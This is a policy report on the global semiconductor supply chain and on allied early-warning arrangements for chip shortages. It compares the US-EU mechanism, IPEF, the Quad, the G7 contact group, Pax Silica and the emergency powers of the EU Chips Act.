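# Allied cooperation on semiconductor supply and early warning of chip shortages

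## How chips are made and why shortages are hard to end

Semiconductor chips are small pieces of silicon that carry electronic circuits, and nearly every modern machine contains some. No country carries out every step of making them. After a shortage between 2020 and 2022 stopped car factories around the world, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others began to set up early warning mechanisms, which are agreed ways for governments or companies to tell one another about current or expected disruptions to chip supply. They also agreed to fund research together and to train workers. Whether these measures can help predict a shortage or make one less severe depends a good deal on how chips are made and how long each step takes.

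### From design to buyer

A chip such as a microcontroller, the small computer that runs a car's brakes or windows, starts as a design. Engineers lay out its circuits with specialised software, often using ready-made blocks of circuitry licensed from other firms. American companies lead this step. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's trade association, puts the American share of 2022 revenue at 51% in chip design and 68% in design software and licensed circuitry.

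The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Some designers own their fabs, while others hire a foundry, which makes chips to order. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Inside the fab, machines deposit a thin layer of material on the wafer, print a pattern on it with light (a step called lithography), etch away what the pattern does not protect, and repeat these steps for each layer.

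Five economies (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) held 87% of the world's wafer capacity in September 2025, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*. The order among them changes with the type of chip:

| Type of chip | Typical use | Largest capacity, in millions of wafers a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Controlling electric current | China 6.28, Taiwan 2.42, Japan 1.60 |
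| Analog | Handling sound, radio and sensor signals | China 3.64, Taiwan 2.09, United States 1.90 |
| Logic, 20 nanometres and above | Microcontrollers | China 4.23, Taiwan 2.48, Japan 1.24 |
| Logic, below 20 nanometres | Phone and AI processors | Taiwan 1.55, United States 0.84, China 0.39 |
| Standard memory | Working memory and storage | South Korea 4.58, China 2.37, Japan 2.21 |

These figures are rough because many fabs can make several types of chip, and the OECD counts such a fab's whole capacity under each type.

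The nanometre figures are names for manufacturing processes, and a smaller number means a newer process. Mature chips come from older processes, and leading-edge chips come from the newest, today 5 nanometres and below. The car's microcontroller is a mature chip, probably made on a process between 22 and 90 nanometres. A country's rank in advanced logic depends on which processes count as advanced. The United States ranks second with the OECD's cut-off of 20 nanometres. Using a cut-off of 10 nanometres, Varadarajan and colleagues found that Taiwan and South Korea had almost all the capacity in 2022 and the United States had none.

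The finished wafer goes to another plant, often in another country, which cuts it into chips, mounts each chip in a protective package with electrical contacts, and tests it. China and Taiwan have nearly 60% of the capacity for this work, and Southeast Asia has about 20%. The microcontroller then goes to a parts maker, perhaps through a distributor, and reaches the carmaker inside a brake unit. According to Bean and Kuehn's *Building Resilient Supply Chains*, a chip's components may have covered more than 25,000 miles and crossed more than 70 borders by the time the chip reaches its final destination.

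An AI accelerator, a processor designed to train and run AI models, is more demanding to make. It needs a leading-edge fab, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The amount of HBM limits how much of an AI model can stay close to one processor before engineers have to split the model across several, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* explains. Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one closely connected unit. The memory comes mainly from South Korea, while TSMC makes most of the processors and leads in packaging. A shortage of leading-edge fab capacity, HBM or advanced packaging holds up the finished accelerator.

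### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step that so few firms or countries control that its loss would stop production elsewhere. The clearest is lithography, where the Dutch company ASML has 87% of the market and is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that fabs need for processes of 5 nanometres and below. Three companies, two American and one Japanese, hold 70% to 80% of the market for machines that deposit and remove material. Japan leads in many of the ultra-pure chemicals used in chipmaking, and China does most of the world's mining and refining of gallium and rare earths.

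The most commonly cited measure of this concentration is that the supply chain has at least 50 points where a single region holds more than 65% of the market. The figure comes from a 2021 study by the same two organisations that Varadarajan and colleagues wrote for. Even where supply is concentrated, chipmakers can sometimes find alternatives. Two Ukrainian companies supplied over half of the purified neon that chipmakers used before Russia's invasion in 2022. Bean and Kuehn report that chipmakers including TSMC and South Korea's SK Hynix then had to find other suppliers, and did. Chipmakers have no alternative supplier for ASML's best machines.

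Fabs are slowly becoming less geographically concentrated. Varadarajan and colleagues expected more than 40% of capacity below 10 nanometres to be outside Taiwan and South Korea by 2032, most of it in the United States. Their forecast may overstate Europe's share, since the European fabs they listed included a project in Germany that Intel later cancelled. The OECD is more cautious, and notes that most planned investment is going to economies that already lead. Those economies include the United States, so the two views are compatible.

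### The shortage of 2020 to 2022

In the spring of 2020 the pandemic closed car factories, and carmakers, expecting a long slump, cancelled their chip orders. Meanwhile, people working and studying at home were buying laptops, games consoles and network equipment, and chipmakers sold the freed capacity to the makers of those devices. Car sales recovered within months, but when carmakers reordered chips, they had to wait behind other customers.

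Then, in February 2021, a winter storm cut power to fabs in Austin, Texas. In March, a fire stopped production at a Renesas fab in Naka, Japan. Renesas is a major supplier of car microcontrollers. That summer, Covid restrictions closed packaging plants in Malaysia. Buyers rushed to reorder, and some asked for more than they needed in the hope of getting enough.

Germany's car output in 2021 was 34% lower than in 2019, and as low as in 1975, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The chip shortage caused only part of that drop, since the pandemic had already cut output in 2020, before the shortage took hold. Comparing output with the industry's plans is probably fairer. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that carmakers worldwide built nearly 8 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than expected, which some analysts estimated cost them more than $210 billion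 in revenue.

The rise in demand behind these losses was moderate. In the department's survey of more than 150 companies, median demand among chip buyers was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. But most fabs were already running at more than 90% of capacity, so they could add little output. Buyers had also run down their stocks, from a median of 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, the department found. A car needs all its chips, so one missing microcontroller that costs a few dollars will keep an otherwise finished vehicle at the factory.

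Carmakers also have little influence over TSMC, the largest foundry. Chips for cars brought in 4% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 66%, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

### Weeks, months and years

Moving existing chips takes days or weeks. They are small, light and valuable enough to send by air, so most of the delay comes from finding them and agreeing who gets them.

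In an existing fab, a wafer typically takes about three months to process, longer at the leading edge, and packaging and testing add several weeks. TSMC's inventory, much of which is half-made wafers, stood at 87 days in mid-2026, which is loosely consistent with these times. The lead time, the time from order to delivery, can be far longer because an order must wait for a slot when the fab is full.

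In *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, that is, to reach high volume with few defective chips. So the first chips come after two or three years and full output after three to five. Construction of TSMC's second fab in Arizona was complete by April 2026, but workers were still installing equipment in October, and TSMC planned volume production for the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October call. In July, Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity for it and ramp it up.

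Spending more does not shorten these times much. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, but in April Wei still expected supply to be very tight through 2027.

A warning one month ahead comes too late for new chips to be made and delivered. A buyer can still look for stock at distributors, save scarce chips for its most important products, or leave out features such as a car's heated seats. A government can find out who holds stock, speed it through customs and ask suppliers to supply hospitals first. These measures spread the shortage without reducing it, and a factory with five days of stock may have stopped before the month is out.

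An existing fab can make a chip within six months. That may also be enough time for a buyer to approve a second supplier or redesign a circuit board around a chip that is easier to get, although safety testing in cars can take longer. Chipmakers can shift some capacity. TSMC moves work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines and is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and about three-quarters of the fabs that make mature logic can also make something else. Fabs that can make advanced logic are less flexible, and 96% of the 48 in the OECD's data make nothing else. A fab optimised for power chips cannot switch to memory or logic. The bigger limit is that when every suitable fab is full, one buyer's extra order displaces another's. Six months' warning is still useful then because it gives a government time to decide who should go without, but it does not increase the supply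 of chips.

With three years' notice, a company can build a fab and a government can subsidise it. But the fab will only just have opened when the shortage begins, and it will have to use an existing process. The forecast also has to be right about which chips will be scarce. A fab begun in 2021 in response to the shortage of car chips would have reached full output between 2024 and 2026. By July 2026, TSMC was describing demand for mature chips as "not that strong" outside a few areas such as power management and image sensors, and it planned to wind down two of its older fabs.

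### Lost supply, surging demand and withheld goods

How much warning anyone can hope for depends on the cause.

Earthquakes, fires and wars cut supply suddenly, and usually nobody can predict them. Early notice still helps, because chips that have already left the damaged plant keep reaching customers for weeks. If a fab reports on the first day which products it has lost, buyers can use those weeks to look for other suppliers. Prompt reporting can also prevent needless alarm when the damage is small, as it was at TSMC after the April 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, where the company soon restored full production.

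A surge in demand has no clear start, because it builds up over several quarters while every plant works normally. The memory shortage that AI data centres caused in 2026 developed this way. Order books contain signs of a surge, but a company looking only at its own orders cannot easily tell lasting demand from panic buying. Once existing fabs are full, the shortage will end only if new capacity is added or demand falls. Long notice therefore matters more for demand surges than for any other cause of shortages, but it is also hardest to get for them.

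Governments can also restrict exports. In 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and it did not fully restore South Korea's trading status until 2023. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023. In such cases the factories are intact and the goods exist, so the government can end the shortage as quickly as it started it. Until then, buyers rely on stocks and substitutes. Only the government planning the restriction is certain to know about it in advance, and it may not want to warn anyone. Agreements among allies do not guarantee a warning either, since Japan and South Korea were both allies of the United States in 2019.

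Real shortages often have several of these causes at once. The 2020 to 2022 shortage began with a shift in demand and got worse with each plant closure. According to an OECD working paper, the industry's high fixed costs and concentration also contributed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sorts Europe's disruptions since 2020 differently, into global crises, individual shocks and a lasting mismatch between supply and demand. Its example of an individual shock is Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Classified by cause, this is a case of withheld goods, because buyers ran into trouble when China blocked exports of the company's chips in 2025.

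### Why no country sees the whole chain

A carmaker knows its parts suppliers but often does not know which fab made the chips inside the parts, or where the fab bought its chemicals. The fab knows its direct customers but may not know whether their chips end up in cars or washing machines. Governments know less than either. They can question companies on their own territory, but most of the chain is elsewhere. The Commerce Department's survey was voluntary and took place in the autumn of 2021, about a year into the shortage.

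The OECD built its semiconductor database partly from commercial sources and concluded that they were too patchy and too thin on technical detail to answer governments' main questions. It could not tell what type of chip 375 of the fabs in its data make. The OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain* recommends that governments share what they know about markets and policies, so that countries with fabs, packaging plants or car factories can combine their information.

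Even then, future demand would remain uncertain. TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and their customers, so it probably has as good a view of demand for leading-edge chips as anyone. Yet Wei said in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

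## What governments have agreed to tell one another

Between 2022 and 2024, the United States and its partners set up at least nine arrangements for exchanging information about the supply of chips or the materials used to make them. A much broader one, Pax Silica, followed in December 2025. Almost all of them rest on statements and memoranda rather than treaties, so what each would require a government to do if a fab burned down needs close reading.

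The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, shows what a full duty to warn looks like. If an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people there, the state where it happened must immediately report its time, place and nature, then keep supplying data and answer other states' questions. These duties are binding. The chip arrangements can be compared on the same five points: who must give warning, what information they share, what triggers a warning, what must follow, and whether any of it is binding. Their terms will inevitably be looser, because a chip shortage is harder to define than a radioactive leak.

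### The United States and the European Union

The most developed arrangement came out of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum that the US government and the European Commission set up in 2021. At its second meeting, near Paris in May 2022, the two sides announced plans to look for weak points in the chip supply chain, alert each other to looming shortages and avoid outbidding each other with subsidies. *Opportunities and Pitfalls for U.S.-EU Collaboration on Semiconductor Value Chain Resilience*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the plan. The council's working group had already named its main concerns, which were mostly mature chips: older logic chips, analog chips and optoelectronic chips, which convert between light and electricity.

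By the end of 2022 officials had turned the plan into two administrative arrangements, which are understandings between government departments that don't need parliamentary approval. One created the early warning mechanism. Under the second, the two sides tell each other what public support they give to chipmakers. In the joint statement from the council's April 2024 meeting in Leuven, Belgium, which the White House published, the two sides describe the mechanism's purpose as identifying actual or potential disruptions and "enabling early action". They add that it had already helped them monitor the markets for gallium and germanium, two metals whose export China restricted in 2023.

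They also wrote that they "intend to extend" both arrangements for three years. The statement contains no threshold for how large a disruption must be before it is reported, no deadline for reporting one, and no steps that either side must take on hearing of it, so Washington and Brussels each decide what to report. That may be good enough for a sudden loss of supply, since a fire or an export ban is easy to recognise. A surge in demand is harder to recognise, and without an agreed measure, such as lead times passing a certain length, officials can always wait for another month of data.

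The information governments exchange on subsidies may help them predict supply furthest in advance. Governments usually promise subsidies years before a new fab reaches full output, so an official who knows which projects have won them can roughly predict which types of chip will have more capacity several years later. The prediction is only rough because some companies drop their projects, as Intel did in Germany.

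### Arrangements in Asia and the Pacific

The United States, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea should know the most about chip supply, since between them they lead in chip design, advanced fabs and chipmaking chemicals. Senior officials from the four held their first formal meeting by video in February 2023. Taiwan's foreign ministry said afterwards that they had discussed the resilience of the supply chain and possible areas for cooperation. It did not announce an agreement, a list of products or a warning procedure.

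Taiwan's political status and South Korea's business in China help explain this. None of the other three governments recognises Taiwan as a state, which makes a formal treaty awkward. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, have large fabs in China and sell a great deal there, so Seoul had reason to keep the group low-key.

In August 2023 the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea announced at Camp David a pilot early warning system run through their embassies. *US, Japan, South Korea Promise to Improve Supply Chain Monitoring* (2023), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes it as a periodic exchange of information among the three countries' missions in a "select set" of other countries, which the leaders did not name. Embassies are a sensible choice because diplomats in a mining country may hear of a strike or a planned export rule before buyers at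 home do, and diplomats from three countries will pick up more than those from one.

The leaders chose critical minerals and rechargeable batteries for the pilot. The three governments said they were already cooperating on semiconductors elsewhere. The pilot could therefore help chipmakers by giving early notice of problems with a raw material, but it would not cover a fire in a fab or a jump in orders. The governments also exchange reports on a schedule rather than in response to a disruption.

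At their September 2024 summit, the leaders of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) welcomed a memorandum of cooperation on a semiconductor supply chains contingency network, through which the four countries would work together on risks to supply. The leaders did not say what would activate the network or what its members would then do. Of the four, only the United States and Japan were making chips on a large scale at the time, so most of the useful information would have to come from them.

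The only treaty in the set is the supply chain agreement of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), a US-led economic pact. The pact's 14 members include Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and most of the large economies of Southeast Asia, where much chip packaging takes place. The agreement came into force in February 2024 and covers many goods besides chips. According to Mayer Brown, it created a Supply Chain Council, which meets once a year to map supply chains and deal with bottlenecks, and a Crisis Response Network. In an emergency, members can use the network to share information and ask one another for help.

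The network depends on members in trouble asking for help, and the others then decide what they can offer. A member that sees trouble coming but expects to manage alone need not tell the others. The treaty is therefore better suited to helping a country that is already short of something than to getting early warning from one that knows a shortage is coming. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, do not belong to IPEF and so are outside the network.

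### The G7, the OECD and agreements between pairs

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 industry ministers set up a contact group on semiconductors. Each government names officials whom the others can reach. The group's topics include research priorities, the effects of other countries' market practices and channels for coordinating in a crisis. The arrangement is modest, but having named contacts helps in the first hours after an accident.

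Officials from OECD member countries and some partner economies use the OECD's Semiconductor Informal Exchange Network, which began in 2023, to compare policies and data, drawing on the OECD's mapping of the industry. The network is less concerned with emergencies, and it probably contributes most to early warning through shared definitions. Without these, governments with different cut-offs for "advanced" chips could misread each other's figures.

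Japan has two bilateral agreements that address chip supply disruptions, neither of which is a treaty. In May 2022, its industry ministry and the US Department of Commerce agreed on principles for chip cooperation, including coordinating their emergency response to shortages. In July 2023, Japan signed a memorandum on semiconductors with the EU that covers early warning of supply disruptions, research and skills.

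### What the Pax Silica declaration contains

On 12 December 2025 the US State Department hosted a summit in Washington and launched Pax Silica, an initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in the early discussions, and some press accounts list them as founders, but neither had signed by the end of December, according to Fortune (2025).

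The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and general. Its signatories affirm, recognise, believe, encourage, seek and intend, but they never use the word "shall". They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", invest together in every layer of AI technology, and protect investors from overcapacity and dumping. Their firmest commitment is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the technology. The declaration does not contain the words "shortage", "disruption", "warn" or "notify". The closest it comes to information sharing is a passage on cooperating to enforce the signatories' own rules against "undue access, influence, or control" of sensitive technology, which concerns keeping technology from outsiders rather than warning partners of chip shortages.

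Two versions of the declaration are in circulation. The one just quoted is in a Lithuanian government file. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a sharper one in December 2025. It refers to "coercive" dependencies, "state-backed" overcapacity, and keeping networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern", and it cites President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy. It is unclear which governments signed which wording. OCAC News, a Taiwanese government outlet, described the members' commitment in June 2026 as reducing "excessive dependencies", which matches the milder text. Governments that trade heavily with China would presumably find it easier to sign a version without the language about countries of concern. The difference does not matter for early warning, because neither version requires signatories to share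 information.

Singapore's digital ministry called the declaration non-binding two days after the summit (MDDI, 2025). The European Commission regarded its own signature as non-binding too, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

### From seven signatories to 25

Membership grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026. India followed in February, on the last day of the AI summit it hosted. Bhandari (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, had expected India to sign later. Sweden joined in the spring, and Norway became the 15th signatory in May, as GovConExec reported.

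The largest group joined at a second Washington summit in late June. The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signing as a complement to the chip legislation it had just proposed. The Netherlands, Germany, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama also joined that week. Digital Policy Alert counts ten new signatories and OCAC News nine. Nine fits better with the total of 24 that IANS, an Indian news agency, gave in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Italy signed at a ceremony in Brindisi in July, and Decode39's *Italy picks a side on AI. Rome joins the U.S.-led Pax Silica* described the decision as a choice of sides. By August ITIF counted 25 signatories, and by late 2026 there were 27, including Portugal, Paraguay and El Salvador.

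Other governments have looser ties to Pax Silica. Estonia became an observer in June and signed a separate declaration on spreading the use of AI, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). ITIF counts 35 countries behind that declaration. Counts of Pax Silica's "members" sometimes include countries that have backed only the AI declaration.

Some signatories can help pay for or move goods but have little to report about the state of the world's fabs. When Norway joined, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed the initiative, pointed to the country's sovereign wealth fund and minerals. Panama's value lies in its shipping. The Dutch and German signatures matter more for information about chips, because ASML is Dutch and Germany has both fabs and a large car industry.

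### Taiwan's position

Taiwan, the leading maker of advanced logic chips, has not signed the declaration. The State Department left it off the list of participants it published before the first summit. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported that Helberg then insisted Taiwan "was at the table" and had joined the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors. In January 2026 Taiwanese and American representatives signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles, according to the Taipei Times (2026). A deputy minister represented Taiwan at the June summit, and OCAC News described Taiwan's status there as "non-signatory participant".

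The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that US officials have hinted Taiwan may one day sign the Pax Silica declaration. In August it still had not signed, though it has a separate semiconductor agreement with Washington, according to TaiwanPlus' *US Diplomat Calls Taiwan Key Partner in AI Supply Chains*. Given what the declaration contains, Taiwan's signature alone would do little for early warning. Its absence will matter if Pax Silica's members later build a warning system and reserve it for signatories, because most of them would then learn of trouble at TSMC second-hand, through Washington or from the company.

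### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a further Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). The signatories recognised the importance of addressing supply chain disruptions, which the 2025 declaration did not mention. They also agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technology and critical infrastructure that need protection. Sensitive technology includes components, materials and know-how, while critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, energy networks and digital platforms.

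They proposed five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the adoption of AI in key industries, supply chain cooperation, secure industrial and logistics hubs, and security and resilience. An early warning mechanism would fit most naturally in the supply chain group, if its members want one.

How the groups will work is still undecided, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), on a Chinese news site, reports that the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or a binding system of joint export limits. Citing the *Financial Times*, it also reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign later that week. Some EU governments worried that the rules were too broad and would limit their freedom to make their own technology policy.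 The Bureaucracy Times article, published on 3 December, still listed only ten signatories.

In August the State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a project under the Pax Silica name. The system, starting in Panama, would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, assess the risk of each sensitive shipment and speed approved cargo through customs. It could show officials that deliveries of a component were slowing, but its stated purpose is to verify cargo. A slowdown in shipments also appears weeks or months after a fab has lost production. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that the department had chosen a contractor. The department had described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public grant listing showed total funding of zero.

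### The arrangements compared

The table gives the answers that the governments have made public.

| Arrangement | Who speaks | What they share | What triggers a warning | What must follow | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-EU mechanism (2022) | US government and European Commission | Signs of disruption, subsidies, market intelligence on mature chips | An actual or potential disruption, of any size | "Early action", left undefined | No |
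| US, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea (2023) | Senior officials | Views on supply resilience | None announced | Nothing announced | No |
| US-Japan-South Korea pilot (2023) | Embassies in selected countries | News of priority goods, first minerals and batteries | None; the exchange is periodic | Nothing specified | No |
| Quad contingency network (2024) | Four governments | Risks to chip supply | None announced | Nothing announced | No |
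| IPEF supply chain agreement (2024) | 14 governments | Supply maps, emergency information | A member calls on the crisis network | Members confer and decide what help to give | Yes, but help is discretionary |
| G7 contact group (2024) | Named officials | Policies, market practices, crisis contacts | None announced | Nothing specified | No |
| OECD exchange network (2023) | Officials of members and partners | Data, definitions and policies | None | Nothing | No |
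| EU-Japan memorandum (2023) | European Commission and Japanese government | Signs of disruption | A disruption, of any size | Nothing specified | No |
| US-Japan principles (2022) | US and Japanese ministries | Information on shortages | A shortage, left undefined | A coordinated response, left undefined | No |
| Pax Silica declaration (2025) | Nobody | No warning information | None | Nothing | No |

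The commitments are weakest on triggers, the events that would require a government to warn the others. Where governments name a trigger at all, they don't specify how large the disruption must be, so a government can stay silent without breaking its promise.

The arrangements also overlap considerably. Japan belongs to eight of the nine that exchange some kind of information about supply. If a fire like the one at the Renesas fab in Naka in 2021 happened today, Japanese officials could plausibly report it through seven of those eight, but they would have no agreed deadline for doing so and no rule about which partner to tell first. The EU has gone further within its own borders, where its law lets the Commission monitor chip supply and intervene in a crisis.

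### Watching for surpluses as well

Governments also use several of these channels to watch for an oversupply of chips. The United States and the EU fear that Chinese subsidies will lead to more mature chips than the market needs, push prices down and drive other makers out of business. Buyers would then depend on China for the same cheap parts that were in short supply in 2021.

In the Leuven statement, the US and the EU said they would continue to collect and share non-confidential information about such practices in mature chips. They also committed "to consult each other on planned actions", which is firmer than anything they wrote about shortages. The US government had begun surveying in January 2024 how companies use mature chips in products that matter to national security, and the EU was gathering information too. The Pax Silica declaration also mentions overcapacity, and the G7 contact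 group discusses market practices.

There is a good case for tracking chip shortages and surpluses together, because both tasks need much of the same data: how much capacity exists, how much of it is in use, what is under construction and how prices are moving. But the two tasks can also conflict. Figures on a surplus may lead to tariffs, so a carmaker that buys cheap Chinese chips has little reason to volunteer that information. Companies may also give less complete answers about shortages if they suspect that the government will use the same data in a trade dispute.

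### Which channels still meet

Most of the older arrangements date from Joe Biden's presidency, and Donald Trump's administration, in office since January 2025, has focused on Pax Silica. The Trade and Technology Council's ministers did not meet between the Leuven meeting and Biden's departure, and tariff negotiations have dominated economic relations between Washington and Brussels since then. The early warning mechanism's three-year extension, agreed in 2024, would expire in 2027. Officials can exchange warnings without a ministerial meeting, so the mechanism may have continued without the council, but it could also have lapsed without an announcement.

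The Quad's foreign ministers met in January and July 2025, and at the second meeting they launched an initiative on critical minerals. The group therefore survived the change of US president, though it gave more attention to minerals than to chips. The foreign ministers of the United States, Japan and South Korea also kept meeting in 2025, but this is only weak evidence that the three countries' embassies still exchange supply reports.

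IPEF was most at risk from the change of administration, since Trump had promised during his campaign to scrap it. He did not withdraw from its supply chain agreement when he took office, and the other 13 members can use the crisis network among themselves. The OECD has also continued its work, producing capacity figures for September 2025. Governments say little publicly about working-level contacts in any of these channels, including the group with Taiwan, although a warning would pass through those contacts.

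### How much a non-binding promise is worth

Critics of Pax Silica say its members have promised very little. CEPA, a Washington think tank, finds the criteria for joining unclear and the commitments to act vague, and doubts that an "America First" administration will build an alliance that benefits all its members. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, told Decode39 that the initiative was sound but "nascent", and that the test would be whether members turn political agreement into coordinated action. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for the initiative, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent.

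Past failures give the critics some support. CSIS lists three earlier attempts at broad economic cooperation between the United States and the EU, in 1995, 1998 and the 2010s, all of which failed because of disputes over regulation and farming. The promise to avoid subsidy races was similarly weak from the start, because American states pay much of the cost of attracting fabs and may not feel bound by federal commitments to the EU.

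The first argument for informal arrangements is that they are quick to agree and flexible. Seven governments agreed on the Pax Silica declaration at a one-day summit, whereas a treaty takes years to negotiate and ratify. Helberg emphasises the initiative's flexibility and practical projects, according to IANS. Durante, of the National University of Singapore, told Fortune that a small founding group makes it easier to coordinate early on sensitive matters. He added that further growth would depend on concrete mechanisms such as financing, standards or joint procurement. The group has since more than tripled in size with few of these in place, which suggests he overestimated how much governments would want in place before signing.

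The better argument against legally requiring governments to share chipmakers' data with one another is that companies would probably become less willing to provide it. Chipmakers guard data on their customers, stocks and suppliers, and they distrust governments that demand it. When the US Department of Commerce asked companies for such information in 2021, some hesitated for fear of losing trade secrets. The administration then warned that it might compel them under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. CSIS describes the backlash, including a South Korean observer's remark that the data was "something unshareable even with the U.S. government". European companies fear that American security agencies would see their data, while American companies worry about EU competition authorities.

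But informality protects only the information officials already have, and they often have very little. CSIS notes that an advanced ASML machine contains hundreds of thousands of components from nearly 800 suppliers, and that even equipment makers do not always understand the most distant parts of their own supply chains. Informal goodwill would not have helped South Korea in 2019 either, when a partner government was the one restricting the chemicals.

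A binding treaty would not solve these problems either. IPEF's agreement is binding, but it still lets each member decide whether to share information and whether to help, because that was as much as 14 governments would accept. A treaty does offer some protection against neglect, because a new administration has to withdraw from it openly, whereas it can let an administrative arrangement lapse by not answering messages.

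On balance, the critics are right about Pax Silica, which includes no way to warn of shortages. They are less right about the US-EU mechanism and the G7 contact group, whose commitments are loose but include a defined task or a person to call. CSIS concluded in 2022 that modest, achievable goals were better than ambitious ones that governments would miss. Without a treaty, governments could make modest improvements by agreeing on a list of chips and materials to watch, a lead time beyond which each side reports, and a promise to answer within a day or two. They could also publish how many alerts they send each year, which would show outsiders whether the channels are being used and would reveal no company's secrets.

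## The European Union's legal powers to monitor and respond

The European Union's Chips Act allows the European Commission to act on a warning, whereas the channels described so far leave governments free to do nothing. The Commission can, for example, order a chipmaker to supply a maker of hospital equipment before its other customers. The Act is a regulation that took effect on 21 September 2023 and applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal published in June 2026 with an evaluation of how the existing rules had worked, would replace the Act but keep its three emergency powers.

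### From routine monitoring to an alert

The Commission first maps which European products and industries depend on chips and where they rely on foreign suppliers. It uses this map to derive early warning indicators, which are measurements that should change before a shortage becomes obvious. The proposal's examples include unusual increases in lead times or prices, new export restrictions, and the closure or takeover of an important company. The Commission also tracks customs data through an internal system called SCAN, and since 2023 companies have been able to report disruptions through an online alert system.

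Each member state is supposed to identify its "key market actors", the companies on which many others depend, and watch for events that could stop these key companies from operating. At this stage companies decide for themselves what to tell the authorities.

The findings go to the European Semiconductor Board (ESB), which consists of member state representatives and is chaired by the Commission. The ESB gives advice and cannot issue orders to companies. It held ten full meetings in its first two years.

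If the danger grows, the next step is an alert. In the proposal's version, a national authority that learns of a risk of serious disruption must tell the Commission without undue delay. The Commission must then call an extraordinary meeting of the ESB, consult the relevant non-EU countries and ask national authorities how well prepared their key companies are. At the meeting, governments discuss how bad the disruption is, whether it might justify emergency powers, and whether to buy chips together as a precaution.

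A warning from an international partner sets off the same procedure. The United States and Japan have no legal duty to warn the EU, but if either sent a warning of a serious risk, the Commission would have to act on it. "Serious disruption" has no numerical definition, so officials must judge when a slow build-up of orders has become serious.

### Activating the crisis stage

The Commission gains emergency powers only in the crisis stage, and the proposal keeps the 2023 rules for activating that stage. Serious disruptions to the supply chain, or serious obstacles to the chip trade within the EU, must be causing significant shortages of chips or the materials used to make them. Those shortages must also prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products that critical sectors use, to the point of seriously harming how those sectors function.

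The critical sectors are defence and security, health care, energy, water and sewage, transport, food, banking and finance, digital infrastructure, space and public administration. Car manufacturing is not among them. A shortage that stopped car factories would probably qualify as a crisis only if it also, for example, kept ambulances off the road. According to the European Commission's evaluation, the 2021 shortage affected medical equipment, energy installations and defence systems. A case for emergency powers would have had to rest on those effects rather than on carmakers' losses, which were the best known. Some disruptions since 2023 fell short of a crisis partly because they hit sectors that are not on the list.

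Keeping the list short makes sense because emergency powers mostly redirect chips from one buyer to another, so no industry would have priority if all of them were on the list.

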